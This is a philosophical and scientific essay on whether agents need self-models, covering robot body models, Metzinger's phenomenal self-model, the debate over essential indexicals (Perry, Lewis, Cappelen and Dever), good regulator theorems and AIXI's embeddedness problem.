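A body model represents more than the effects of one movement. The best-known form in humans is the body schema, which *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) defines as the brain's representation of the body's structure and position for use in movement. According to the paper, it begins to develop before birth. Fetuses start to move spontaneously at about seven or eight weeks, and once touch receptors develop, these movements produce sensations. Later, fetuses touch themselves, often on the most sensitive areas, such as the mouth and feet. The developing brain can learn regular connections between movement and sensation from these experiences.

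Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that learned about its body in a loosely similar way. Their paper *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006) is now mainly of historical interest as robotics, but it is still one of the clearest examples of a self-model. The robot had four legs and sensors for the tilt of its body. It did not start with a description of how its parts fitted together. It worked as follows:

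1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program searched for body plans that would have tilted in the same way in a physics simulation. Usually several different plans fitted.
3. The program looked for a movement about which these plans disagreed. The robot made that movement, and the result favoured some plans over others.
4. After repeating these steps, the program used the best plan to search for a way of walking in simulation, and the robot then tried it on the floor.

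When the researchers removed part of one leg, the tilt readings no longer matched the model's predictions, so the program revised the model and found a different gait. The model passes the whole test because it covaried with the body, the robot used it to choose a gait, and it was wrong from the time of the damage until the revision. The robot could also use it to evaluate gaits it had never tried. But the engineers supplied the simulator and the search procedure, so the robot worked out its own shape without having to discover that it had a body.

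Rodney Brooks had argued for the opposite approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), where he held that a robot can often use the world as its own best model by sensing what it needs when it needs it. His six-legged robot Genghis walked without any central plan of its body. Small independent controllers ran the legs. One controller swung a leg forward if it was in the air. When a leg was forward, another pushed the remaining legs back a little, which moved the robot along. A gait emerged from these local rules.

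Genghis had no body plan, but it did have some information about its own body. The controller that pushed the legs back used the summed positions of all six, and a faulty position reading could have made it respond wrongly. Genghis therefore represented one quantity about itself, which is enough for the lenient test. It probably had no self-model by the stricter test, because it couldn't use that quantity to work out how it would move if it tried something else. Both robots walked, so walking doesn't require a self-model in the stricter sense. We can't tell from this comparison how much the model helped with recovery from damage, since the robots differed in many other ways and local feedback can also compensate for some injuries.

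A robot that builds a body model also has to settle what to include in it. Liesner and Kunde think a system needs some "private" signals, which only one object in the world can produce, because control alone is too broad a test. When you move your eyes to the left, everything on your retina shifts, yet the visible scene is not part of you. A robot may likewise detect that it controls its mirror image, but it would be a mistake for it to include the image in its body. For humans, the private signals are sensations such as touch and the sense of limb position. When a ball hits your hand, other people can see it, but only you feel it. In a robot, pressure sensors and joint-angle readings might do the same job. How far tools and artificial limbs can nevertheless come to feel like parts of the body is a question about where the agent ends.

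### Metzinger's phenomenal self-model

Nothing so far requires a self-model to be conscious. In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls the conscious part of a person's self-model the phenomenal self-model. It includes her felt posture, her emotions and the thoughts she experiences as her own. He argues that this model, together with the organism that has it, is enough to explain why she experiences being someone, so there is no need to posit a separate self.

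The explanation depends on what Metzinger calls transparency. A conscious representation is transparent if the person who has it can't tell through introspection that it is a representation. When you look at a cup, you seem to be in direct contact with it because you have no access to the brain processing that produced the experience. Metzinger compares this to looking through a clean window and seeing the bird outside but not the glass. Representations can also be opaque, as in a lucid dream, where the dreamer knows that her mind created the scene around her.

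According to Metzinger, most of the self-model is transparent. A person experiences herself sitting at a table with a sore knee, rather than a model of someone sitting there. If parts of the model became opaque, she might still use them to control her body without feeling that she *was* what they portrayed. This is one possible interpretation of some reports of ego dissolution. In Metzinger's usage, only conscious representations can be transparent or opaque, so the distinction does not apply to the 2006 robot.

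Metzinger can answer the objection that if the self is a kind of illusion, someone must have the illusion, because an error needs only a system with a false representation. The robot's body model was false after the robot lost part of its leg, though there was nobody inside to be deceived. Dan Zahavi's *Being Someone* (2005) raises a more serious problem. It argues that Metzinger rejects only the idea of the self as a separate substance. Many philosophers use "self" more modestly, for the first-person character of experience, which Metzinger's theory seems to describe rather than deny. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "self". Both philosophers can accept that people have conscious self-models and that these guide action.

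Olaf Blanke and Metzinger later asked how little of this is needed for a sense of self. *Full-body Illusions and Minimal Phenomenal Selfhood* (2009) lists three ingredients: identifying with one's body as a whole, experiencing oneself as being at some place and time, and experiencing the world from a perspective. They hold that agency isn't required, so someone lying in a warm bath, attempting nothing, could have all three. Their evidence includes illusions in which people who are standing still come to identify partly with a body they see in front of them.

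This seems to conflict with what Liesner and Kunde call sensorimotor approaches to the self, which hold that only agents can develop a self. Nguyen and colleagues similarly treat an agent's sensorimotor activity as a prerequisite for the minimal self to emerge. But both sides could be right, because it may take years of movement to acquire a sense of self that then continues while one does nothing. And even if Blanke and Metzinger are right that a sense of self can exist without action, it doesn't follow that action can exist without a sense of self, which is the claim at issue for minimal agency.

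### Training a network to register its own actions

In *From Prediction to Self*, Evan Ye tries to observe a self-model forming in a small simulated network that starts without one. Ye added one component at a time and checked for a variable that met three criteria: it improves prediction, a simple decoder can read it, and the network maintains it unaided. The network's task throughout was to predict the next values of a signal, usually one with four channels.

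| Stage | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The network predicts the signal and does nothing else | Its internal activity forms a stable pattern that recovers after a disturbance |
| 2. Action | The network's state now produces an action that changes one channel | After Ye disconnects the action, accuracy recovers to 74.8% of its earlier level, against 57.2% in a control |
| 3. Encoding | Extra training pushes the network to register whether it acted recently | A decoder detects only 12.3% of the moments just after an action |
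| 4. Feedback | The network receives a fading trace of its own actions | The figure rises to 56.5% |
| 5. Timing | The network learns to predict before it learns to act | The figure rises to 66.3% |
| 6. Measurement | Ye compares predictors with and without access to the action | Access to the action removes 80.7% of the prediction error |

In the control at stage 2, the actions had the same statistical properties but didn't depend on the network's state. Ye calls the result of stage 3 the encoding gap. The network could compensate for its actions when predicting the signal, but once an action had stopped, its internal state hardly showed that it had occurred. Making the actions stronger or using a more complex decoder didn't help. The trace did:

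new trace = 0.95 × old trace + 0.05 × size of current action

With no further action, the trace falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 steps, the length of the period the decoder had to recognize. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. The improvement is large but not very surprising, because the trace is a record of the network's recent actions. Ye supplied most of the content of the self-representation from outside, and the network preserved some of it. The failure at stage 3 is more informative, since it suggests that a system can allow for its own actions without representing them in an easily readable form.

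Ye's measure for the last stage is agency gain, the difference between two squared prediction errors:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Suppose a channel would have read 1, the action adds 2, and noise adds 0.1, so the actual value is 3.1. A predictor with access to the action predicts 3, for a squared error of 0.01. One without access predicts 1, for a squared error of 4.41. The agency gain is the difference, 4.40. It measures how much knowing the action improves prediction, not how much agency a system has. If an action never varies, even the predictor without access can learn its effect, and the gain falls to zero. Someone leaning steadily on a door to keep it shut would therefore score zero. Random actions score very well, with access to the action removing 98.8% of the error, compared with 80.7% for actions the trained network chose.

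Ye therefore also measures how much the predictor's error grows when he replaces its information about the action with zero. The error grew about 17-fold for the trained network and not at all at the earlier stage. But he acknowledges that the untrained network's actions were close to zero during this test, so there was hardly any information to remove. Even at that stage, the predictor depended on the action when the actions were large.

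When Ye removed the trace from the final network, access to the action still reduced the error by 81.1%, compared with 80.7% before. This may be the most important result for the question of self-models, because the input that made recent action readable at stage 4 did not improve this measure of prediction. A decoder shows the experimenter that information is present in a network, but to meet the second condition of the test, the network has to use the information itself.

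Ye's best evidence for use comes from a separate experiment. He trained a network with real control over the signal and a comparison network to register whether they were currently acting, and each succeeded more than 90% of the time. He then stopped this training and ran both with all their parameters fixed. The first network stayed at 94.9%, while the comparison network fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only when it is useful for prediction. The difference is striking, but the explanation is doubtful, because training affects a network by changing its parameters. With those fixed, the comparison network could not gradually discard a useless representation. Perhaps constant small corrections during training had kept its accuracy up.

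Most of the results also come from a single random starting point, and the signals are very simple. The network could not identify which other agent had caused a change, and attempts to extend deliberate action to a two-dimensional world failed. Ye makes no claim about consciousness. *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* gives a general reason not to draw conclusions about people from such systems. Many different algorithms can achieve the same goal, so a machine that matches a person in one ability may use a different mechanism.

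Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, tested whether detecting one's own actions changes later behaviour. He rebuilt Ye's two predictors in a simulated agent that had to avoid an action with an immediate reward and a delayed harm. In one version, the agent's long-term learning depended on scores for whether an event was its own, whether it had caused the event and whether the event mattered. Han multiplied the scores, so a zero on any of them prevented learning. In the other version, he switched this learning off. Agency gain was almost identical, at 0.828 with this learning and 0.825 without it. Both versions avoided the harm while they could use a memory of particular events. After Han erased that memory, the version with long-term learning always avoided the harm and the other never did. In a harder task with 24-dimensional observations, the avoidance rates were 74% and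 0%.

This system clearly registers its own causal role and makes no lasting use of it, but Han may not have found something an agent must have. He switched off the only channel through which experience could leave a permanent trace, so it is unsurprising that none remained. He argues that this kind of learning is necessary for agents that develop a self, but lasting changes in behaviour don't generally depend on it. Räz's line-guarding program learned from rewards alone to block its attacker, without ever checking whether it had caused those rewards.

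## Does acting require thinking of oneself as “I”?

A system can have a model of itself without any thought it would express with "I". The four-legged robot of 2006, for example, didn't have to think of the body it modelled as its own. Philosophers call thought about oneself as oneself first-person or *de se* thought, and many hold that action depends on it. Morgan (2023) quotes a typical statement by Colin McGinn, that the thinking we do while actively engaged in the world "seems shot through with indexicality". An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.

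### The shopper and the two gods

The best-known example is in John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, up one aisle and back down another, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. Eventually Perry realized that he himself was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

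Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He seems to have stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". If we replace "I" with his name, "He came to believe that John Perry was making a mess" explains his stopping only because we assume that he also believed "I am John Perry". For a man who took himself to be Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it equally well. Descriptions such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store" have the same problem, and so does pointing. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself and thought "*he* is making a mess", he would have pushed his cart faster.

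The word "now" seems to work the same way. A professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and knows it begins at noon sits in his office until he comes to believe that it begins *now*.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without indexicals such as "I" and "here". One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every impersonal fact, Lewis concludes that they lack knowledge of another kind. On his theory, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who found out which one he was would ascribe to himself, for example, the property of living on the tallest mountain.

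Lewis uses the gods to make a point about knowledge, but the case extends easily to action. Suppose both gods want the thunderbolts to stop. The one who throws them ought to lower his arm, but he doesn't seem able to work out from his complete knowledge of the world that the arm is his.

From cases like these one can build an argument about action in general:

1. A change in what Perry believed explains why he stopped.
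2. No belief that leaves out "I" explains it, unless we also assume a belief that brings "I" back in.
3. Every other action resembles Perry's in this respect.
4. Therefore no action has a complete explanation that leaves out first-person thought.

Perry argued for the first two steps in his 1979 paper and said little about the third. He concluded that we should distinguish what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their carts, but each has a belief about a different person. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant.

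Something like the fourth step follows almost immediately from Lewis's theory, on which even someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. But then "every action needs a self-ascription" just means that every action that comes from belief needs a belief. The conclusion is interesting only if acting requires a belief about *which individual in the world* one is.

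### Is "I" special?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked this line of thought in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They regard Perry's case as an instance of a general puzzle that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege: a person can think of one thing in two ways without realizing that it is one thing. For example, Lois Lane wants to interview Superman and knows that Clark Kent is in the next room, but she goes in only when she learns that Clark is Superman. Her belief that Clark Kent is next door explains why she goes in only if we add her belief that he is Superman, but nobody infers from this that action in general requires thoughts about Superman.

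If we replace "I" with another term, we may still need "I" to explain the action, which would distinguish it from "Superman". Whether we do depends on how we describe what the agent wants. If Perry wants that *he himself* not make a mess, he needs a belief about himself in the same form. If he wants that John Perry not make a mess, then "John Perry is making a mess" connects directly with his desire, and neither mentions "I". Something must still connect the decision that John Perry should fix the sack to the movement of a particular pair of hands, and most of the dispute is about what that has to be.

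*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) compares two explanations of the same action, a man called François ducking under a table to avoid a bullet.

| | With first-person thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | I am in danger | François is in danger |
| Desire | That I be safe | That François be safe |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, I will be safe | If François ducks under the table, he will be safe |
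| Action | François ducks | François ducks |

They think the right-hand column can be complete as it stands. They also give an example in which the explanation doesn't mention the agent under any name. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her to be safe, so he closes it.

### An agent that works from a list

To show how impersonal beliefs and desires could lead to action, Cappelen and Dever describe an agent that has an inventory of the actions it can perform. Its beliefs and desires are all impersonal, and they produce impersonal intentions such as "François ducks". The agent compares each intention with its inventory and acts only if it finds a match. François ducks because "François ducks" is in his inventory. Anais, standing next to him with the same beliefs and desires, doesn't have "François ducks" in hers, so she runs for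 help instead. The model also applies to the extended case of the two gods. If the intention "the thunderbolt-thrower lowers his arm" has a match in only one god's inventory, that god lowers his arm without needing to find out which god he is.

They offer the model as a proof of concept and don't claim that people work this way. The conclusion they dispute covers every possible action, so one possible agent that acts without first-person thoughts is enough to refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, Ofra Magidor makes essentially the same point about bodies. Two people with all the same beliefs may do different things because of how their bodies work. For example, to run, Jack lifts Jack's legs and Jill lifts Jill's.

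Dilip Ninan objects that Anais can duck too, even though she can't perform François's ducking. If François's attitudes lead him to duck, the model ought to explain why the same attitudes don't lead her to duck. Cappelen and Dever reply that shared beliefs and desires never guarantee similar actions under every description. For instance, two people with the same attitudes may not both do something dangerous if only one of them is in a dangerous place. Cappelen and Dever predict the same action only for agents who also share their available actions, and only when we describe the action as "François ducks" rather than "ducks".

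Stephan Torre offers a harder case, in which Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. "François ducks" is in her inventory and she has every reason to make him duck, yet presumably she won't. It seems that she would first have to believe that *she* can do this. Cappelen and Dever deny that agents need such beliefs. They point out that a runner may be convinced that she can't finish an ultramarathon, but still keep going and finish. This example is weaker than they need, since the runner presumably knows that she is the one running. Their appeal to habit is more convincing. Infants begin with abilities they know nothing about, discover some of them by flailing, and tend to repeat whatever brought a reward. Such a tendency could explain why François ducks and why magic never occurs to Anais, without either of them having a belief about what they can do. Cappelen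 and Dever admit that they have only sketched this explanation.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot, Robbie, which keeps a map of the world in GPS coordinates. A marker labelled "R" gives Robbie's own position, but the map represents R like any other object. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book closest to R, moves to close the distance, and uses its arms. The designers then add target maps as goals, so Robbie no longer has to wait for commands. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that Robbie acts, although it doesn't know which object on the map it is.

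R is part of a self-model by the test used for the electric fish and the 2006 robot, since it tracks Robbie's position, guides its movements and can be wrong. It is less clear whether Robbie lacks first-person thought. Suppose two such robots share one complete map with markers R1 and R2. The first has to measure distances from R1 and the second from R2. Since the map is the same for both, something else must determine which marker each robot uses, such as a line in its program. Cappelen and Dever can say that a line of code isn't a belief. Their opponents can say that giving one marker this unique role simply is thinking of an object as oneself. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "first-personal" covers whatever suffices to produce action, the thesis is true only by definition.

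Ruth Millikan's view falls between these positions. She holds that each of us has an "active self-name" in thought, a name for somebody we know how to move directly. We may express it with the word "I", but it isn't an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context in which we use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes her as asking, "What has know how to do with indexicality?" If she is right, Perry's case doesn't establish that action needs indexical thought. But her view gives little support to the idea of agency without a self-model, because an agent with an active self-name still represents itself and uses that representation in a way it uses no other.

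### Two defences of the first person

José Luis Bermúdez tries to supply the argument that would extend Perry's point to every action. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in their review of his *Understanding 'I'*, set out his premises roughly as follows:

- An explanation of an action by someone's beliefs and desires is incomplete if it is possible to have all of those beliefs and desires and not act.
- A person who has every attitude in an impersonal explanation won't act if she believes that she isn't the person those attitudes are about.
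- It is always possible for her to believe this.

So if François has hit his head and thinks he is someone else, he can have every attitude in the right-hand column of the table and stay on his feet.

Cappelen and Dever answer that Herman's reasons for closing the door don't refer to Herman, so they don't include anyone he could fail to recognize as himself. They also think that Bermúdez's standard for a complete explanation is too strict. If Alex picks up a glass of water because she is thirsty, her thirst explains what she did, even though she could have been just as thirsty while tied to a chair. Explanations of action assume normal conditions, and confusion about who one is may be as abnormal as being tied up. They parody the standard by pointing out that Alex wouldn't pick up the glass if she believed that doing so would cause the torture of everyone on earth, yet an explanation of why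 people drink doesn't have to mention their beliefs about torture.

The parody succeeds against the argument as stated, but the two beliefs affect action in different ways. Alex's belief about torture outweighs his reason to drink. François still has his reason to protect François, but because of his confusion he should now act on it by shouting a warning instead of ducking. For someone who can think about several people, himself included, what it makes sense to do depends partly on which of them he believes he is.

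Bermúdez also asks why anyone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to her that she might have won. The point holds for raffles, because the organizers announce a name or a number and the winner has to connect it with herself. Thirst doesn't require this step, because someone who feels thirsty doesn't have to work out who is thirsty.

Matthew Babb takes a different approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia groups with related arguments by others. Practical reasoning is about what one will do *oneself*, and it ends in an intention that one can fulfil only by doing the thing oneself. Anais may want François to duck, and she may get him to duck by shouting, but she can't carry out his intention to duck. "François ducks" therefore looks like the wrong content for an intention. However, the encyclopedia points out that the content needn't be "that I duck" either. It might be "to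 duck", with no subject. The person who has the intention is then the one who must duck to fulfil it, but no part of the intention has to stand for that person.

### The people who speak of rain and never of a place

Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) had already explained how this can work. It describes the Z-landers, a small, isolated group who never travel or hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for the place where they live. When one of them sees rain, she says "it is raining", and the others close their windows and pick up their umbrellas. Rain in Z-land makes what she says true, and rain in the next valley would not. But no part of her sentence stands for Z-land, and no part of her thought needs to. Perry calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent of what she says.

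The Z-landers manage without representing where it is raining because the place never varies. They only see rain in Z-land, and their umbrellas only protect them from rain there. If they got a telephone and began to hear about rain elsewhere, they would close their windows needlessly until they learned to keep track of places.

An animal that sees food ahead can move toward it without a state that stands for itself. The food is ahead of that animal in particular, but the animal doesn't need to represent this, because its eyes always show what is ahead of it and its legs move only its own body. Perry calls such ways of finding things out "self-informative" and such ways of acting "self-effecting".

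This also explains what the puzzle cases have in common. A trail of sugar, a mirror or a raffle announcement can carry information about anybody, so a person who learns about himself from one of these still has to realize that the information is about him. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) describes a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. He could hear about Fritchey's heroism and admire him only as a stranger. Yet he would presumably still drink when thirsty and pull his hand away from a hot stove.

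A simple agent's physical connections, then, can be enough to make it the one that acts. When a bacterium delays its next tumble because the sugar around it is increasing, no signal has to specify which cell should keep swimming, because its receptors control only its own motors. Cappelen and Dever call it the "overrepresentation fallacy" to infer that an agent must represent whatever its success depends on. A baseball player who catches a fly ball has to keep a certain rate of change constant as he runs, but he needs no beliefs about rates of change. Similarly, if Robbie's arm were fixed in place, the program could trigger it whenever a book appeared at a certain location, without representing that the arm was there. Even a person who believed she was the whole universe would move only the limbs that her nerves reach.

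The word "now" may be harder to replace than "I". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Morgan argues that even if an active self-name could replace "I", no non-indexical item in thought could replace "now". The professor's case supports him, since the professor can know every date and time in his calendar and still stay in his chair. But the bacterium responds when the signal arrives, so it doesn't have to represent the time of action, just as it doesn't have to represent itself.

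A robot with no marker for itself depends on its wiring being right. If someone crossed the cables so that it received another robot's camera images, it would reach for books that weren't there, and it would have no false belief about its own location to correct. Wiring is enough only while the connections stay the same and no information about the agent arrives by other routes. Many animals may meet these conditions most of the time. Perry's case therefore doesn't show that every action requires thinking of oneself as "I", although he may well be right about people in situations like the one in the supermarket.

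### Velleman and Korsgaard on human action

David Velleman and Christine Korsgaard argue that action in the full human sense involves a conception of oneself, which is more than an "I"-thought.

Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that weeks of accumulated grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharp. His desires and beliefs caused what he did and made sense of it, so on the common theory of action he acted. Velleman thinks the man could still say that his resolution did it and he did not. In this paper, Velleman says that what is missing is a motive to act in accordance with reasons. Elsewhere he describes this motive as an interest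 in understanding what one is doing, which inclines a person to do what makes sense given her idea of herself. That idea has to be first-personal, because she is trying to make sense of her own behaviour, not that of somebody who happens to be her.

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts from the ability to reflect on one's motives. A frightened person can notice her fear and ask whether it is a good reason to run. She needs some principle to answer, and by acting on that principle she makes herself the author of what she does. Korsgaard had argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that many of our reasons come from "practical identities", which are descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as parent or teacher. A teacher may stay late to help a student because she wouldn't otherwise think of herself as a good teacher.

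The intention "to run" may have no subject, but a person who asks whether her fear justifies running has to represent herself, because she has to recognize the fear as hers. Frankfurt's smoker has to do the same with her craving. If fear moved her legs directly, she would run without asking the question.

Neither philosopher applies this requirement to every agent. Korsgaard holds that other animals act too, but their instincts settle how they respond, so they don't face the question of whether to act on a motive. Velleman distinguishes full-blooded human action from behaviour that merely has a motive. Their arguments therefore concern self-conscious agency and give no reason to think that a bacterium or a cat needs a conception of itself. They may not cover everything adults do on purpose, either. A driver who brakes for a child in the road has no time to consult her idea of herself, although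 she could explain afterwards why she braked. Responsibility may not require full-blooded action in Velleman's sense. The man who ended his friendship without realizing it still said the hurtful things, and his friend would probably blame him for them.

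## Does good control require a model of the controller?

Even if an agent can act without thinking about itself, it may need a self-model to act well. Several theorems seem to support this, because their conclusion is that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model. Whether they apply to self-models depends on what the model has to represent.

### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the oldest of these theorems in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to the changing state of a system so as to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measure steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome is predictable:

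H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the outcome and p(z) is the probability that it takes the value z. Suppose the weather would leave a greenhouse at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, each equally likely. If the controller does nothing, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it heats by 10 degrees on cold days and cools by 10 degrees on hot days, the temperature is always 20 and the entropy is 0. (A controller that kept the greenhouse at 10 degrees would also score 0, so the measure rewards constancy, whether or not the tomatoes survive.)

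Now suppose the controller has two identical heaters and tosses a coin on cold days to decide which to use. It regulates just as well, but it is more complicated than it needs to be. The theorem says that if a regulator is as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary, its response depends only on the state of the system:

response = h(state)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the function h maps the states of the system to the states of the regulator. In this example, the controller's settings (heat, do nothing, cool) are a coarse copy of the weather.

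This is much weaker than the title suggests. The coin-tossing controller is a good regulator, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The function h can even be constant. If the greenhouse had vents that opened and closed automatically, the best controller might do nothing in any weather, and it would still count as a "model" of the weather. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this notion of a model is far too permissive for the theorem to be evidence that agents need internal models.

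Even a stronger version of the theorem would not show that a regulator needs a model of itself. The proof involves the system's state, the regulator's response and the outcome, and it doesn't require the regulator to have information about itself. Conant and Ashby conclude from the theorem that a brain must model its *environment* to keep an animal alive successfully and efficiently.

### Agents with bodies

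*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator has a model of its environment, even if it can't fully observe that environment. The proof relies on redefining "having a model" so that a system has one if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment.

For example, a simple heater has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "hot" at 21 or above, and "fine" in between. "Cold" switches the heater on, "hot" switches it off, and "fine" leaves it as it was.

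| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Sensor | Next heater setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Fine | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Hot | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Fine | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

Once the heater and the room are in one of these four combinations, they always remain within these four, and the temperature is always acceptable. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

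These beliefs also change sensibly. Suppose the heater is on, so that it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20. A step of heating would bring the room to 20 or 21, and a reading of "fine" rules out 21, leaving only 20. The heater stays on, so the observer again says it believes "19 or 20". This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but it is true, and Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget information in this way.

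They define a good regulator as an agent that can, from some starting point, keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change consistently with what it does and senses, and goals that are always satisfied if those beliefs are true.

The proof is short because the beliefs redescribe a set of states that the agent and environment never leave. This makes the theorem general, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem covers the doorstop, and say it may not be a good idea to take this interpretation seriously. A detective, by contrast, rules out suspects as clues come in, so one would expect the beliefs attributed to her to reflect what she knows.

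Virgo and colleagues find that even when an agent regulates itself, as an animal does when it keeps its body temperature steady, the theorem yields a model of the agent's environment rather than a self-model. The acceptable states may be states of the agent, but the beliefs attributed to it are about what lies outside it.

However, this depends on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. If the agent is the whole animal, body temperature is one of its own states. If the agent is only the brain, body temperature belongs to the environment and the theorem attributes beliefs about it to the brain, so the same physical process counts as modelling the animal's own body. Virgo and colleagues say the observer chooses the boundary, so their theorem can't settle whether an animal has a self-model.

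### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a more demanding definition of a model, as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. They show that if an agent can pursue many different multi-step goals, anyone can work out those probabilities by observing what it would do for each goal.

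Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We give a robot a choice of two goals: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than 30 times. The robot's first move must commit it to one of them. If it is good at achieving goals, it will pick the likelier one. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, we can estimate the probability from its choices alone, even if it never reports an estimate.

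If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.40 when n is 5 and about 0.08 when n is 101. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model at all. Richens and colleagues prove this by describing an agent that chooses optimally for such goals whatever the probabilities are. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their world and to less capable agents.

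A world model of this kind covers the consequences of the agent's actions, but not how the agent comes to choose them. It gives the probability that a particular state will follow if the agent takes a particular action in its current state. The robot needs to know what happens if it pulls the lever, which doesn't require knowing anything about its own processor. If the state of the world includes the robot's arm, the model will include the arm too, so the theorem can imply some representation of the body, but not of whatever chooses the robot's actions.

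The proof's assumptions also exclude agents that can be destroyed, damaged or improved, which are the cases where such a representation would seem most useful. Richens and colleagues assume that every state of the world can be reached from every other state, so nothing irreversible can happen. An agent can't be destroyed, because no sequence of actions would then lead back to the state before its destruction. They also treat the agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions, so no event can damage or improve the rule.

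### AIXI, a planner outside its world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the clearest example of an agent with no model of itself as part of the world. It is a mathematical ideal that no one could run as a program. It corresponds to the ideal planner in the second test case, which models everything except itself.

At each step AIXI performs an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It chooses its action at step k, looking ahead to step m, as follows:

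a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(e_k) max(a_k+1) Σ(e_k+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × ξ

ξ = Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The sum in the second line covers every program q that would output the percepts e_1 to e_m if it received the actions a_1 to a_m as input. In words, the calculation goes like this:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world turns actions into percepts.
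2. Discard the programs that would have produced different percepts from those received so far.
3. Give shorter programs more weight. A program of 10 bits, for example, counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits.
4. For each action available now, work out the total reward to expect, assuming that every later action will also be the best one available at the time.
5. Take the action with the highest expected total.

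Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without thinking that the game is computing her. Similarly, each program q receives AIXI's actions as input from outside, so it doesn't have to model what produces them.

AIXI does make one assumption about itself, through the "max" in its formula. When it evaluates an action, it assumes that it will still be there later, choosing the best action by the same calculation. This assumption resembles a self-model, but it is part of the rule for choosing actions rather than one of the hypotheses AIXI tests, so no percept can lead AIXI to revise it.

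AIXI's hypotheses also can't include AIXI itself, because they are all computable and no computer could carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. A computer that ran AIXI would have to be more powerful than any computer its hypotheses can describe.

### The anvil

Critics worry that if someone built AIXI and gave it a robot body, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. It could learn how anvils behave and predict that this one would flatten the machine under the robot's camera. But it cannot represent that this machine performs the calculation that chooses its actions, so its plans would still include actions to take after the anvil had fallen.

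AIXI can, in a sense, represent an end to its experience. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the mathematics allows the interaction to stop, and one can treat this as zero reward from then on. But AIXI has no particular reason to connect that ending with the anvil. It has received percepts at every moment so far, and a program that predicts more of them is usually shorter than one that predicts a sudden stop when a heavy object lands in a certain place.

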